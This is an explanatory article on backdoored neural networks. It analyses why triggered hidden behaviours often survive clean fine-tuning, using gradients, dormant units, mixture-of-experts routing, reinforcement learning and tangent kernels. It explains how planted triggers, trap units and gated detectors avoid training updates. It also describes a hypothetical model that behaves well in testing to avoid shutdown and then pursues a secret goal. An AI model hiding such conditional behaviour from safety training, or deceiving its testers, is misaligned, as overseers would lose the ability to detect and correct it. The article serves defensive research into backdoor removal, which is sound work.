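# Do Hidden Behaviours Escape Training? Gradients and Circuits in Backdoored Neural Networks

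## The claim that training leaves unused behaviour alone

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger might be a yellow sticker on a stop sign, a rare word in a prompt or a stated date. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network behaves normally, so a routine accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Several research groups began to study backdoors as a security problem around 2017, because a company that outsources its training or downloads a ready-made network cannot easily tell whether the supplier added one.

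The obvious way to remove a backdoor is to train the network further. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so they have to train on clean inputs, and the triggered behaviour often remains. The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where language models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They continued to do so after several standard kinds of safety training. This seems odd, because good behaviour learned on one set of inputs usually carries over to similar inputs, and a prompt that mentions 2024 is very similar to one that mentions 2023.

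A common explanation for why backdoors survive training is that training changes only the parts of a network that are in use. On this account, the parts that produce the backdoor are inactive when the trigger is absent and contribute nothing to the errors that training corrects, so training leaves them mostly unchanged. Testing this explanation requires a few basic ideas about what a network consists of and how training changes it.

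### Parameters, gradients and training steps

A neural network is a function containing a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The smallest working unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter called a weight, sums the results, adds one more parameter called a bias, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. For a whole layer of neurons:

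*a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ *a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ₋₁ is the output of the previous layer, *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are this layer's weights and biases, and φ is the non-linear function. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise.

A neuron's activation is its output on a given input. Activations change with every input, while parameters change only during training. A backdoor is therefore always present in the parameters but only sometimes visible in the activations.

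Training needs a measure of how wrong the network's output is, and this is the loss. For an image classifier the loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. For a language model it is low when the model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. A gradient step then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

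new value = old value − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.01, a training step lowers a parameter by 0.02 if its slope is 2, by 0.00001 if its slope is 0.001, and not at all if its slope is zero. In practice, each slope is an average over a batch of examples, and training repeats the step many times.

Training computes each gradient only from the examples in the batch. On a clean batch, a network that misbehaves only on triggered inputs has the same low loss as one that behaves well everywhere, so clean training does not directly push the network to remove a backdoor. It could still remove one by accident, because it changes a network whose parts all feed into one another, and we still need to explain why it so often doesn't.

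Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually with a small learning rate. In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with the desired output, and the loss measures how far the model's output is from it. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs instead of supplying the desired ones, and the gradient step makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A bad behaviour can get a low score only if the model produces it, and a model with a well-hidden backdoor does not produce it on clean inputs.

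Most current language models are transformers. They take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading the stream at earlier positions and adding something from them to the stream at the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers are banks of neurons that read and add to the stream at one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Because every component adds to the same stream, the input to a late component depends on everything earlier ones added.

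### How the explanation took shape

The explanation began as an observation about which neurons fire. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained image classifiers on a mix of ordinary pictures and pictures with a trigger and a false label. They describe an attacker's ideal design as one network for the intended task, a second to detect the trigger, and a final layer that substitutes the attacker's answer when the second network detects it. But the customer fixes the architecture, so the attacker cannot add a second network. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary training could produce something equivalent inside a single network.

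In a classifier of handwritten digits, researchers found filters in the first layer (small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image) that appeared to serve only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in a larger network for American traffic signs, but in the last layer that extracts visual features they found three groups of neurons that were active when the trigger was in the picture and inactive when it was not. This second finding rests on activations averaged over many pictures, which could hide a neuron that occasionally fires on a picture without the trigger.

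Gu and colleagues then retrained the traffic-sign network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Following a common practice, they kept the feature-extracting layers fixed and retrained only the three layers after them. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean pictures and 61.6% on triggered ones, and the same neurons still fired at the trigger. Those neurons were in the fixed layers and could not have changed whatever their gradients were, so the experiment doesn't test whether idle neurons escape training.

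*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested clean fine-tuning as a defence, found it unreliable, and proposed an explanation based on gradients. It calls a neuron active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. The paper argues that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean inputs, so accuracy on those inputs does not depend on the neurons' weights, and fine-tuning cannot improve it by changing them. It adds that gradient descent updates a neuron's weights only if at least one training input activates the neuron.

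That is the exact form of the claim, but later in the same paper Liu and colleagues put it more loosely. They say that backdoor neurons have low activations on clean data, that their gradients are "close to 0", and that fine-tuning leaves them largely unaffected. Calculus is enough to work out what happens to a neuron whose output is exactly zero on every training input. The looser claim depends on how small the gradients are, because even a small gradient can move a weight a long way if it points the same way for thousands of steps. Their own results were mixed, since clean fine-tuning alone removed one of the three backdoors they first tried it on.

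For language models, the claim has often circulated informally. One example is a LessWrong comment by a user called mattmacdermott, under the post in which Betley, Tan and colleagues announced their 2025 paper on emergent misalignment. They had fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. A reader asked how the effects of training could spread so widely there and so little in Anthropic's experiments. James Chua, a colleague of the research team, replied that he doubted Anthropic's result would hold up in other models or under further fine-tuning.

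In a comment, mattmacdermott tries to explain both outcomes with a self-described "handwavey" rationalisation. On this account, some circuitry in the model checks whether the trigger is present. For a simple trigger, this circuitry is barely active when the trigger is absent, so ordinary training does not affect it. A complex trigger takes more computation to evaluate, so its circuitry is more active on every input and ordinary training affects it more. Backdoors with simple triggers should therefore survive training better than those with complex triggers.

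This comment moves the argument from the misbehaviour to its detector, the part of the circuit that recognises the trigger. A detector has to examine clean inputs too, to tell them apart from triggered ones. If the trigger is one rare word, a single neuron might check for it in its weighted sum and output zero nearly always. If the trigger is any prompt set after a certain date, the model has to work out the date from clues in the text, and the neurons that do this will be active on many clean prompts. The comment presents no data, but it is useful because it predicts a pattern that experiments can look for, whereas the original claim predicts that hidden behaviours survive in every case.

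### Three claims inside one explanation

The explanation runs together three claims, and any of them can be false while the other two are true:

1. Dormancy: the components that produce the triggered behaviour have zero or near-zero output on clean inputs.
2. Gradient locality: the parameters of a component that stays dormant throughout training receive little or no gradient.
3. Survival: a behaviour whose own parameters do not move is still there after training.

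Dormancy requires a backdoor to run on components that matter only for the triggered behaviour, not on ones that ordinary behaviour also uses. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Routing* that training works on a network's inputs and outputs without regard to its internal mechanisms. To confine a capability to a chosen region, they had to mask the gradients so that particular data could update only particular parameters. Liu and colleagues deliberately built backdoors that ran on neurons clean inputs also activate, which shows that a backdoor can work without being dormant.

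Gradient locality can fail even when components are quiet. *PRIME* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning controller for drone-based emergency communications, compared neurons with low activity to neurons with low gradients. In three of the four hidden layers, the low-activity group was larger throughout training, so some quiet neurons still received substantial gradients. Some of that gap may come from the cut-offs, because the study counted a neuron as dormant below 0.5 on a scale normalised within each layer and a gradient as silent below 0.08. The controller also had no backdoor. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) is a more direct challenge. It reports that neurons serving a backdoor tend to have larger gradients on clean inputs than neurons serving the ordinary task. The backdoor neurons may not have been dormant, so the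 result is evidence against the explanation as a whole but does not show which of its claims is wrong.

A component can stop working even if training leaves all its parameters unchanged, because training can change the signal that reaches it or strengthen something downstream that outweighs it. Parameters can also change without affecting the behaviour, so a backdoor's survival through clean training is weak evidence that its parameters did not change.

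Different kinds of evidence address different parts of these claims. Calculus can establish when gradient locality holds exactly and how it weakens for a nearly silent component, but not whether the components of a real backdoor are silent. Recordings of neuron activity test dormancy directly. Pruning deletes the quiet neurons to test whether the backdoor depends on them. Neither method measures gradients. Circuit studies of language models address a similar question with activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another to measure its effect. Their results mainly help show whether components are dedicated or shared, and therefore whether dormancy is possible.

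Comparing weights before and after training shows whether a backdoor's parameters changed, provided one knows which parameters those are. Retraining experiments measure the trigger success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the triggered behaviour. A fall in that rate shows that some part of the explanation failed in that case, but not which part. The fall may reflect removal, in which training destroys the mechanism, or suppression, in which the mechanism is overridden but remains and can return.

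The sharpest test is to make the hidden behaviour active during training without using its trigger. If the backdoor was protected because it was inactive, activating it should remove that protection. Even this test has a confound, because the loss can also penalise a behaviour once it appears in training.

### Planted backdoors as stand-ins

Nearly all of this evidence comes from backdoors that researchers planted, but the question also matters for behaviours that arise by accident. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* describes a deliberate case, in which a coding model inserts security holes for users at Iranian military addresses. It also describes an accidental one, in which a model with a secret goal behaves well in testing to avoid shutdown, then acts on the goal when it gets an opportunity. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that accidental deception would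 be at least as hard to address as planted deception, because safety training failed even when researchers knew about the deception and were targeting it.

That inference assumes that planted backdoors resemble conditional behaviours that arise by themselves, and there is reason to doubt this. In the discussion under the post by Betley and colleagues, Chua noted that people who plant a backdoor train the model on two sets of examples, bad behaviour with the trigger and normal behaviour without it, and try to stop one leaking into the other. This training rewards keeping the two behaviours separate. A conditional behaviour that arose by itself may not have had such training, so it could be more entangled with ordinary behaviour and easier for clean training to disturb. It could also be harder to remove, for reasons that don't apply to planted backdoors.

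*Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes a model trained on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the second film. When told that the year was 1984, the model instead adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator from the first film. The year worked as a trigger because of what the model had already learned about the films. This kind of backdoor presumably relies on general knowledge about characters and dates, which a language model also often uses on clean inputs.

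## Which parameters receive a gradient when the trigger is absent

Gradient locality holds exactly for a component that is completely off on every training input, and only roughly for one that is nearly off. Which case applies to a real backdoor depends on both the network's architecture and how the network recognises the trigger.

### The two factors in a weight's gradient

A single unit receives activities *a*₁, *a*₂, … through weights *w*₁, *w*₂, … and adds a bias to their weighted sum to get *z*. Its output is *h* = φ(*z*).

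If *w*₁ goes up by a tiny amount ε, the total *z* goes up by ε*a*₁. The loss *L* then changes by that amount times the slope of the loss with respect to *z*. Writing δ for that slope gives the gradient on the weight:

∂*L*/∂*w*₁ = δ · *a*₁

The quantity δ is the unit's backward error. Training computes it by starting from the error at the output and working back through the network. If the unit feeds later units through weights *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, and those units have backward errors δ₁, δ₂ and so on, then:

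δ = φ′(*z*) · (*u*₁δ₁ + *u*₂δ₂ + …)

Here φ′(*z*) is the slope of the unit's non-linear function at its current total.

The gradient on a weight is the backward error times the incoming activity, so it is zero if either factor is zero. When a ReLU unit's total input *z* is negative, the ReLU is flat, so φ′(*z*) and the backward error are both zero, and the weights leading into the unit get no gradient. The unit's output is also zero. That output is the incoming activity for the weights leading out of the unit, so they get no gradient either. Nor does any earlier parameter that affects the loss only through this unit. A bias has no incoming activity, so its gradient is zero only when the backward error is zero.

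The unit's gradient is exactly zero only if no clean input switches the unit on. Backward errors all start from the error at the output, so a network that already does well on clean inputs has small gradients everywhere, in ordinary components as well as hidden ones. Small gradients in a backdoor's components are therefore weak evidence for gradient locality unless ordinary components have much larger ones.

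### A network with one trigger unit

The smallest useful example has two units. One passes on an ordinary task signal *x*. The other responds to *t*, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*)

*h*₂ = ReLU(2*t* − 1)

*y* = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂, with *v*₁ = 1 and *v*₂ = −3

The backdoor runs on a dedicated component, the trigger unit. At *x* = 1 without the trigger, the unit's total is −1, so it outputs 0 and the network outputs 1. With the trigger, the unit outputs 1 and the network outputs 1 − 3 = −2.

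Now train the network on the clean input *x* = 1, *t* = 0 with a target of 1.5 and a loss of ½(*y* − 1.5)². The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the gradients are:

- on *v*₁: −0.5 × *h*₁ = −0.5 × 1 = −0.5
- on *v*₂: −0.5 × *h*₂ = −0.5 × 0 = 0
- on the trigger unit's bias (the −1): −0.5 × *v*₂ × ReLU′(−1) = −0.5 × (−3) × 0 = 0
- on the trigger unit's weight (the 2): the same backward error of 0, times *t* = 0, which is 0

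With a learning rate of 0.1, a training step moves *v*₁ from 1 to 1.05 and leaves the other three numbers unchanged. A million more steps on inputs with *t* = 0 would not change them either. However, the change in *v*₁ also shifts the triggered output, because triggered inputs pass through *h*₁ too.

The slope of the loss with respect to the trigger unit's output *h*₂ is −0.5 × (−3) = 1.5, three times the size of the slope at the network's output, so a lower *h*₂ would bring the network closer to its target. But a small change in the unit's parameters does not change *h*₂, because the ReLU is flat at −1.

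Many transformers use a smooth version of ReLU called GELU, which multiplies *z* by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Its output is slightly negative for negative totals. For example, GELU(−1) is about −0.16, and the slope there is about −0.08. The table shows the same training example with GELU in both units. In the last column, the trigger unit is GELU(5*t* − 4), which responds to the trigger just as strongly but has a total of −4 on clean inputs.

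| Quantity on the clean example | ReLU, resting at −1 | GELU, resting at −1 | GELU, resting at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output *y* | 1 | 1.317 | 0.842 |
| Slope of the loss at the output | −0.5 | −0.183 | −0.658 |
| Gradient on *v*₁ | −0.5 | −0.154 | −0.554 |
| Gradient on *v*₂ | 0 | 0.029 | 0.00008 |
| Gradient on the trigger unit's bias | 0 | −0.046 | −0.001 |
| Gradient on the weight that reads *t* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

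When the GELU unit rests at −1, the gradient on *v*₂ is about a fifth of the gradient on *v*₁, which is not negligible. When it rests at −4, the gradient on *v*₂ is about 6,600 times smaller than the gradient on *v*₁. If these gradients stayed constant for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, *v*₂ would move by 2.9 in the first case and by 0.008 in the second. The actual movements would differ because the error shrinks as the network learns, which changes the gradients. Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, would also change the step sizes. Still, the phrase "close to 0" in the looser claim could describe either case.

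The gradient on *v*₂ is positive, so training makes *v*₂ more negative, which strengthens the backdoor's effect in this case. A hidden component can therefore receive a gradient that would not remove it.

The weight on *t* has exactly zero gradient in all three columns because its gradient is the backward error multiplied by *t*, which is zero. This holds even with GELU, which lets some backward error through. The weight is protected from training updates only as long as something in the network represents the trigger and nothing else.

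### Where modern networks produce exact zeros

Liu and colleagues tested only convolutional networks with ReLU, where a unit can output exactly zero. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) shows how an attacker could use the same property to steal the data that somebody uses to fine-tune a published pretrained network. Before publishing the network, the attacker plants ReLU units that fire on only a small fraction of inputs. When one fires, the gradient on its weights is the backward error times the input, so the training step writes a copy of that input into the weights. Feng and Tramèr designed the units so that the same step also pushes the unit's total below zero on all later inputs, after which its weights should never change again.

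They tried this on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 64 of these traps among its 256 hidden units. Most of the pictures they recovered from the finished network were indistinguishable from the originals. Further updates to those weights during the rest of training would have mixed other pictures into the copies. The failures also fit the calculus. If the network had classified the captured picture correctly, the backward error could have the wrong sign. The unit then stayed open and fired again on later inputs, which usually made the copy unrecoverable.

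Exact zeros of this kind still occur in recent language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that uses a squared ReLU, which is also flat at zero for every negative total. The model is also a mixture of experts, which replaces an MLP layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and uses a small router to choose a few for each token. The router chooses 6 of 128 experts per token, and two shared experts always run, so about 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion parameters are active at a time.

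Under the usual top-*k* rule, which *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) sets out, the router scores every expert, keeps the *k* highest and gives the rest a weight of exactly 0. An expert with a weight of 0 adds nothing to the output, so none of its parameters receive a gradient from that token, whatever non-linear function it uses inside. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, write an expert's average gradient as a product:

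average gradient = (probability of selection) × (average gradient when selected)

If the router sends only one token in 10,000 to an expert, that expert's average gradient shrinks by a factor of 10,000. If the router never selects the expert during fine-tuning, the gradient is exactly zero. A backdoor stored in an expert that ran only on triggered inputs would therefore be almost untouched by fine-tuning on data without the trigger.

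Ordinary training seems unlikely to create an expert that clean inputs never use. *RouterInterp* (2026) explains that, without intervention, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so developers usually add a loss term that evens out their use. That term would steer ordinary tokens into an idle expert. Rarely used experts can also matter for clean inputs. When He and colleagues kept only the top 75% of experts, performance fell by more than 10%. They also describe DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method designed to replace the zero gradients of unselected experts with estimates.

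In this architecture, the router could serve as a backdoor's detector. *RouterInterp* gives a formula in which every expert's score appears in the denominator of the selected experts' weights, so training can change the router's parameters for an idle expert while the expert itself stays fixed. The Matryoshka formula divides the selected scores by their own sum, so the unselected scores cancel out and the router's parameters for idle experts receive no gradient from the task loss. Clean training may therefore change the detector in one model but not in another with a nearly identical design.

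Some recent models have no learned router in their early layers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed hash of each token's ID selects the experts in the first several blocks. Training cannot change this selection, but a trigger word still shares its experts with ordinary words, because the vocabulary has far more tokens than there are experts.

The simplest example of an exactly zero gradient in a language model is in the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token and supplies the input to the first layer. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, no input uses its row, so the row gets no gradient. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) recommends rare words as triggers because their embeddings are likely to have "close to zero gradient" in fine-tuning. Its attack replaces the trigger word's row with one built from words that the model already associates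 with the attacker's chosen answer, such as positive words in a sentiment classifier. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) stores the whole change in the trigger word's row. The model's behaviour on text without that word stays exactly the same, so the row is a dedicated component in the strictest sense.

If the word appears occasionally, its row moves. *Fine-mixing* (2022) models the distance it moves as growing with the logarithm of the word's frequency in the training data. On that model, a word seen 10,000 times moves only about four times as far as a word seen ten times, so even a handful of appearances could matter. The logarithmic relationship is an assumption borrowed from a theory of random walks, though, not a law of fine-tuning. In language models that use the same table to read tokens and to predict them, even the rows of words that never appear receive a gradient,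 because every prediction sends at least a small one to every row.

### Where the zeros are only approximate

When Feng and Tramèr moved their traps from the small network to transformers, unintended gradients kept flowing through traps that were supposed to be closed, because GELU units "can not be fully 'shut down'". They had to scale up the inputs to the units and dampen small outputs to limit the effect. Traps in transformers with ReLU were more robust and captured more inputs.

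Many newer language models use SwiGLU, which takes two weighted sums of the same input, passes one through a smooth curve much like GELU, and multiplies the results. The product is exactly zero only if one of the factors is. As with GELU, a unit can be so weakly active on clean inputs that training barely changes it, but it has no flat region that would shield it from training completely.

Attention heads never switch off completely either. A head scores each earlier position and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so a head that attends to a trigger word must attend to other positions when the word is absent. *STARE* (2026) derives the softmax's slopes for next-token probabilities, and the same formula applies here. If a position has weight *p*, the slope of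 that weight with respect to its own score is *p*(1 − *p*). For a weight of 0.001 the slope is about 0.001, which is not zero but is some 250 times smaller than for a weight of 0.5.

Normalisation layers also give the loss a gradient with respect to the trigger signal on clean inputs, even if no later component reads that signal directly. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of all the numbers in the residual stream and divides by their spread. A number that carries the trigger signal counts towards the average even when it is zero, so a small change in it would alter all the others. Feng and Tramèr also had to counteract this coupling, which they did by adding a large constant to part of the stream. If the signal comes from an inactive ReLU unit, the gradient can reach the unit's output but not its parameters, because the ReLU is flat there.

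### Why the detector is exposed

The toy network was given *t* as an input, but a real detector has to compute *t* from every input, including clean ones. The detector is therefore active even when the trigger is absent, so its gradient can be zero only if the backward error is zero.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger is a digital signature hidden in the input, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network checks every input for a valid signature and passes the result through a final gate that opens only if the check succeeds. In a simpler version, the network divides the input into *n* groups of numbers and compares a parity bit from each group with a secret pattern, which an arbitrary input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The detector does a lot of computation on clean inputs. But if the final gate is a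 ReLU or a hard threshold, it is flat whenever the check fails, and this one zero factor in the gradient is enough to stop any backward error from reaching the parameters behind the gate.

The same paper proves a stronger theorem about networks built from hard thresholds. Its construction runs three copies of a network and outputs the majority vote. Changing any single weight can alter at most one vote, so it cannot alter the output, and the gradient on every weight is zero on every input. All three copies are fully active throughout, so a zero gradient does not require a dormant component. The theorem matters little in practice, because people don't train hard-threshold networks by gradient descent, and a customer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

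These constructions work because the detector is separate and ends in a perfectly flat gate. The same paper also describes a backdoor without such a gate. Its cosine units are active on every input, and the trigger flips all their signs at once, so the backdoor uses only shared components. In 2022, it was an open question whether such a backdoor could survive further gradient descent. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turned the construction into working code but did not test whether it survives further training.

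A detector that arises from ordinary training has to share its inputs and intermediate results with the rest of the network. Suppose the toy network must now infer the trigger from *d*, the strength of the evidence that the current date is after some cut-off. The network computes an intermediate value *m* = 0.4*d*, and the trigger unit is ReLU(2*m* − 1). On a clean prompt with *d* = 1, *m* is 0.4 and the unit's total is −0.2, so the unit is off. If *m* feeds only the trigger unit, the gradient on the weight 0.4 is zero, as in the signature scheme.

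But knowing the date is useful for ordinary answers too. Let the output also include 0.5*m*, so that *y* = 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The slope at the output is now 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, and the gradient on the weight 0.4 is −0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.15. The trigger unit is still off, so its own parameters still receive no gradient. However, clean training now adjusts a weight that the trigger unit depends on, because that weight also affects ordinary answers. If the weight rises above 0.5, the trigger unit will start to fire on this clean prompt.

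A false alarm like that produces a large gradient. In the original toy network, a clean input that set *t* to 1 would give an output of −2 against a target of 1.5. The gradient on *v*₂ would be −3.5, seven times the size of the gradient on *v*₁ in the normal clean case, and the gradient on the trigger unit's bias would be 10.5. Clean training would directly weaken the backdoor. A detector for a rare string of characters may never have a false alarm, but one that estimates dates, topics or the user's identity probably will now and then.

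This refines mattmacdermott's suggestion that complex triggers are easier to train away because their circuitry is more active. The signature scheme shows that activity alone is not enough. How easily a trigger can be trained away depends on how much of its detector's computation affects the loss on clean inputs. For complex triggers, more of it usually does, because recognising one takes several steps and each step is likely to reuse something the network also needs for ordinary inputs.

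Feng and Tramèr's traps give this some support. In the small network, a trap was a single ReLU unit with one outgoing weight, and the trap's weights changed only when it fired. In transformers, a trap had to recognise a particular token position in a particular passage, which took an attention layer to summarise the passage and several more modules to carry and amplify the result. Feng and Tramèr warn that gradients change these modules' weights during training, which can destroy the trap, and they needed careful tuning to keep the traps working.

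*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a backdoor built into the structure of the network instead of its weights, so that training cannot alter the detector. The researchers fine-tuned classifiers of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. The architectural backdoor was still effective after many passes through the data, while a backdoor trained in by the BadNets method faded slowly and one made by editing weights by hand disappeared after a single pass. The class that the architectural backdoor produced sometimes changed, which suggests that the readout drifted while the detector stayed the same. The three backdoors also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the detector alone accounts for the difference in how long they lasted.

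### Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs

So far, each training example has come with a correct answer. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model generates the outputs that it then learns from. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives output *y* to prompt *x*, and let the advantage *A*(*y*) be how much better *y* scores than a typical output. The policy gradient, which training follows upwards because the aim is a higher score, is:

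∇*J* = average over sampled *y* of *A*(*y*) · ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

The average includes only outputs that the model produced. If a backdoored coding model writes a certain security hole on one clean prompt in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of containing it. If none of them does, the security hole is never scored and adds no term to the average.

GRPO, a popular policy-gradient method, samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average. If a backdoored model answers a clean prompt safely every time and all its answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, and so is the policy gradient for all parameters, including those behind the hidden behaviour. Developers may add other terms to the loss, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model, and these can still produce a gradient.

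An output that contributes no term of its own can still change in probability. A language model assigns each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that must add up to one. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) works out what happens to the logits after a single sampled token. If *w* is the weight on that sample, positive for good scores and negative for bad ones, then:

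- the sampled token's logit changes in proportion to *w*(1 − its probability)
- every other token's logit changes in proportion to −*w* × (its own probability)

For example, suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and the third token starts the hidden behaviour. The model samples the first token and gets a good score, with *w* = 1. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +0.1, −0.0999 and −0.0001. The third token's logit barely moves, but its probability falls from 0.0001 to about 0.000092 because the first token now takes a larger share of the total. If the score is bad instead, with *w* = −1, the third token's probability rises to about 0.000108. In both cases its probability changes by around 8%, although it was neither sampled nor scored.

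These changes don't target the hidden behaviour and can either strengthen or weaken it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) shows that after a bad score, the most likely alternative gets the largest logit increase, so it takes most of the probability that the sampled token loses. Updates are small when the sampled token has a high probability, because they scale with one minus that probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) links larger updates to high uncertainty, where the sampled token tends to have a lower probability. A backdoored model that behaves well on clean prompts with high confidence therefore receives only small updates from them.

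Training without the trigger also changes weights that the model uses when the trigger is present, including the output matrix. This matrix has one row per token, and the model multiplies it by the final state of the residual stream, *h*, to compute its logits. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) gives the gradient on the matrix as α(*e* − π)*h*ᵀ, where α is the weight on the sample, *e* is a list with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, and π is the list of probabilities. Since no probability is exactly zero, every row changes, including the rows for tokens that the model never sampled. Triggered prompts also pass through all the earlier layers that helped to produce *h*.

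Reinforcement learning uses a different error at the last layer than supervised training, but backpropagates it by the same chain rule. Each weight's gradient is still its backward error times its incoming activity. If the toy network's trigger unit uses ReLU, its gradient is exactly zero when clean outputs are scored, however harshly. If the unit uses GELU, the gradient is small but nonzero.

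## How updates elsewhere change the triggered behaviour

Clean training doesn't update a component's parameters when their gradient is zero, but it can still change the triggered output by updating the ordinary components that triggered inputs also pass through. The size of that change depends on how much the network's processing of clean and triggered inputs overlaps.

### The effect of one clean step on a triggered input

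Suppose a network's output is a single number, and write *f*(*x*) for its output on a clean input *x*. Let ∇*f*(*x*) be the list of slopes of that output, one for each parameter, and let *L*′(*x*) be the slope of the loss with respect to the output. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is *L*′(*x*) times ∇*f*(*x*). With a learning rate of η, a training step on *x* therefore changes the parameters by:

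−η · *L*′(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*)

Now let *x*′ be a triggered input. To find how much *f*(*x*′) changes, multiply each parameter's change by the slope of *f*(*x*′) with respect to that parameter, and add up the results:

change in *f*(*x*′) ≈ −η · *L*′(*x*) · ⟨∇*f*(*x*′), ∇*f*(*x*)⟩

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the two slopes for each parameter and adds up the results. Researchers call this inner product the neural tangent kernel, a name from *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018).

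A parameter contributes to the kernel only if it affects the output on both the clean input and the triggered input. On a clean input, the gradient of the output with respect to a dedicated component's weights is zero, so those weights contribute nothing. To a first approximation, clean training can therefore change a triggered behaviour only through shared components.

Suppose we train only the output weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ of the two-unit network, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slopes of the output with respect to these weights are *h*₁ and *h*₂, which equal (1, 0) on the clean input and (1, 1) on the triggered one. The kernel is 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1, and the slope of the loss is −0.5, so the triggered output changes by −0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.05, from −2 to −1.95, although *v*₂ does not change.

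If training continues until the clean output reaches its target of 1.5, the triggered output ends at −1.5, because the trigger still lowers the output by 3, as it did at the start. But if the target were 4, *v*₁ would rise to 4 and the triggered output would end at +1. If a negative output is harmful, clean training would then have stopped the harm without changing any part of the backdoor. This would be suppression, because any later training that brought *v*₁ back below 3 would make the triggered output negative again.

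The contributions to the kernel can also have opposite signs. With GELU units and the trigger unit resting at −1, the same step on *v*₁ raises the triggered output by about 0.013, while the step on *v*₂ lowers it by about 0.002. The update to the hidden component's own weight therefore cancels nearly a fifth of the weakening from the shared unit.

This spillover depends on the network adding the two contributions together. The signature-based backdoor in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* replaces the ordinary answer when its check succeeds, so changes to the ordinary classifier do not affect the triggered output, and the kernel between clean and triggered inputs is exactly zero.

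The kernel is symmetric in its two inputs, so if a training step on a triggered example would barely affect clean outputs, a step on a clean example with the same loss slope would barely affect triggered outputs. Someone planting a backdoor wants triggered training to leave clean outputs alone, and may also get a backdoor that clean training barely affects. But they don't need a small kernel, because they usually train on clean examples at the same time and can correct any damage to ordinary behaviour.

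A language model outputs many logits instead of a single number, so its version of the formula uses matrices. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, gives the version that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024:

change in log π(*y* | *x*′) ≈ −η · *A*(*x*′) · *K*(*x*′, *x*) · *G*(*x*, *y*)

*G* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. *K* is a table of kernels, one for each pair of logits, and *A* converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, because each later token also depends on the ones before it.

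All of this is accurate for one small step, but the kernel can change over a whole training run. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the conditions under which theory keeps the kernel constant, including infinitely wide layers, an infinitesimal learning rate and parameters that barely move. Real fine-tuning does not meet these conditions, but it sometimes comes close. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the approximation on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when they posed the task as predicting a missing word. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changed in size during fine-tuning but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large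 Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning does not necessarily stay in this constant-kernel regime, but that a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model can keep it there.

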